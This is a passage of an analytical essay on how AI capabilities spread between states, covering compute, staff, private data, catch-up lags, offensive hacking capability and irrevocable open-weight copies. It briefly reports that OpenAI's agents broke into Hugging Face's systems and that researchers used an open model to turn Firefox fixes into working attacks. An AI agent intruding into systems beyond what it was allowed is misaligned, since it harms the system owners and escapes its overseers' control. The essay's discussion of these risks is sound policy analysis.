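Dotterrer, a captain in the US Army, uses the term "idea fluidity" for the rapid spread of AI methods through publications, open models and researchers who change jobs. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have, partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, even though the physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades. The materials for AI are on sale around the world, so he expects an advantage to come from using an idea quickly rather than having it first.

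Besides ideas, his argument covers computing capacity, skilled staff and speed of adoption, which he says a country cannot download. The United States has over 4,000 data centres and China about 400, and the largest American operators spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Dotterrer doubts that this American lead will last. In December 2025 the White House allowed the sale to China of Nvidia's H200 chips, from the generation then used in most of the largest computing clusters. China can also generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

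The total number of chips in a country can be a misleading measure of the AI its military can use in combat. A ship that has lost its satellite link has to run its AI model on its own computers, however many data centres its country has. A country with fewer chips overall might have better ones on its ships and drones.

Skilled staff are also slow to replace, because an engineer who adapts a model to one army's maps, radios and habits learns things that nobody writes down, as the builders of stealth aircraft did. Dotterrer, who took part in an Army programme that trains officers in AI, reports that its graduates have worse promotion prospects than other officers because they miss the usual career steps. The Army could therefore still have a model but lose the people it needs to use it.

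Private data can make one copy of a model more useful than another. A state that has spent years mapping a rival's networks can give its hacking system that map, which a thief who takes only the weights won't have. But maps go out of date, and a spy who can steal the weights may be able to steal the maps too. Owners rarely disclose such data, so estimates of its value rest mostly on judgement.

Integrating a model takes time even for the developer's own government, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Claude showed. These barriers could make advantages last longer, as in Horowitz's second possibility, even when models spread as quickly as in the first.

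Dotterrer concludes that the United States must field new models faster, and warns that rivals are gaining the same capability each week a model spends in testing. As in the earlier example of a fading lead, fielding a model faster helps only if the benefit disappears when rivals catch up.

### Does more computing power preserve a lead?

A leader with more chips can train its next model while others are still copying the last one. Dotterrer says that the computation needed to reach the same level of ability falls about threefold each year. If nothing else changed, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 2.1 years to match the leader's present model. If distillation cut the computation needed to a quarter, the wait would fall to about ten months. The measured lags are mostly shorter, so followers must also be benefiting from other things, such as better chips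 or the leader's published methods.

A rival can match each of the leader's models and still remain behind, because the leader will have improved in the meantime. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, although Chinese models have repeatedly reached earlier American scores within months. In the bargaining model described earlier, a single lead of a few months gives the weaker side little reason to attack, but that side might see an unbroken series of such leads as a permanent lead.

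Computing power also matters when both sides have the same model, because the side with more of it can run more copies or let each one work for longer. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex, when it could use 2 million tokens, succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A state that stole a model from a small company could therefore get more from it than the company does, if the state had more chips.

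Extra computing power has diminishing returns for defence. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and each unit of searching has a one-in-ten chance of finding any particular flaw. The leader searches first and repairs everything it finds. A rival with the same model then does one unit of searching and needs to find only one remaining flaw to attack.

| Units of searching by the leader | Flaws repaired, on average | Chance that the rival still finds one |
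|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99% |
| 10 | 65 | 97% |
| 30 | 96 | 35% |
| 50 | 99 | 5% |

In the table, ten times as much searching barely reduces the danger, but fifty times as much almost removes it. In this example, the leader would stay safe after its model had spread only if its advantage in computing power were very large. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so the last few might survive much more searching than the table suggests. The table also assumes that flaws are repaired immediately, which the open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports could not manage.

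### Copies that nobody can recall

When a model spreads, its first owner loses their monopoly, which may give rivals less reason to attack, but nobody can recall the copies. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the model's safeguards or ban a user. The developer can't control a stolen copy either, though fewer people may have it.

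A model can also become more dangerous after its weights are published. Zhipu says that it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Others who held GLM-5.2's weights could have done something similar with enough data, skill and chips. Tests at release therefore cannot show everything that people will later be able to do with a model.

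Open-weight AI models have already made it riskier to publish security fixes. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Withdrawing GLM-5.3 would not remove the threat because people would still have copies, so Mozilla would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

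Defenders can use the same copies. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that open systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. These points can both be true, because a company with its own security engineers can use an open model much more easily than a hospital without them.

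One developer's restraint cannot prevent this kind of lock-in if others can build an equal model. Suppose five companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a one-in-five chance of doing so this year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is about two in three. Rules could lower each company's chance, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks does not so far cover open models. An American framework also would not bind Zhipu.
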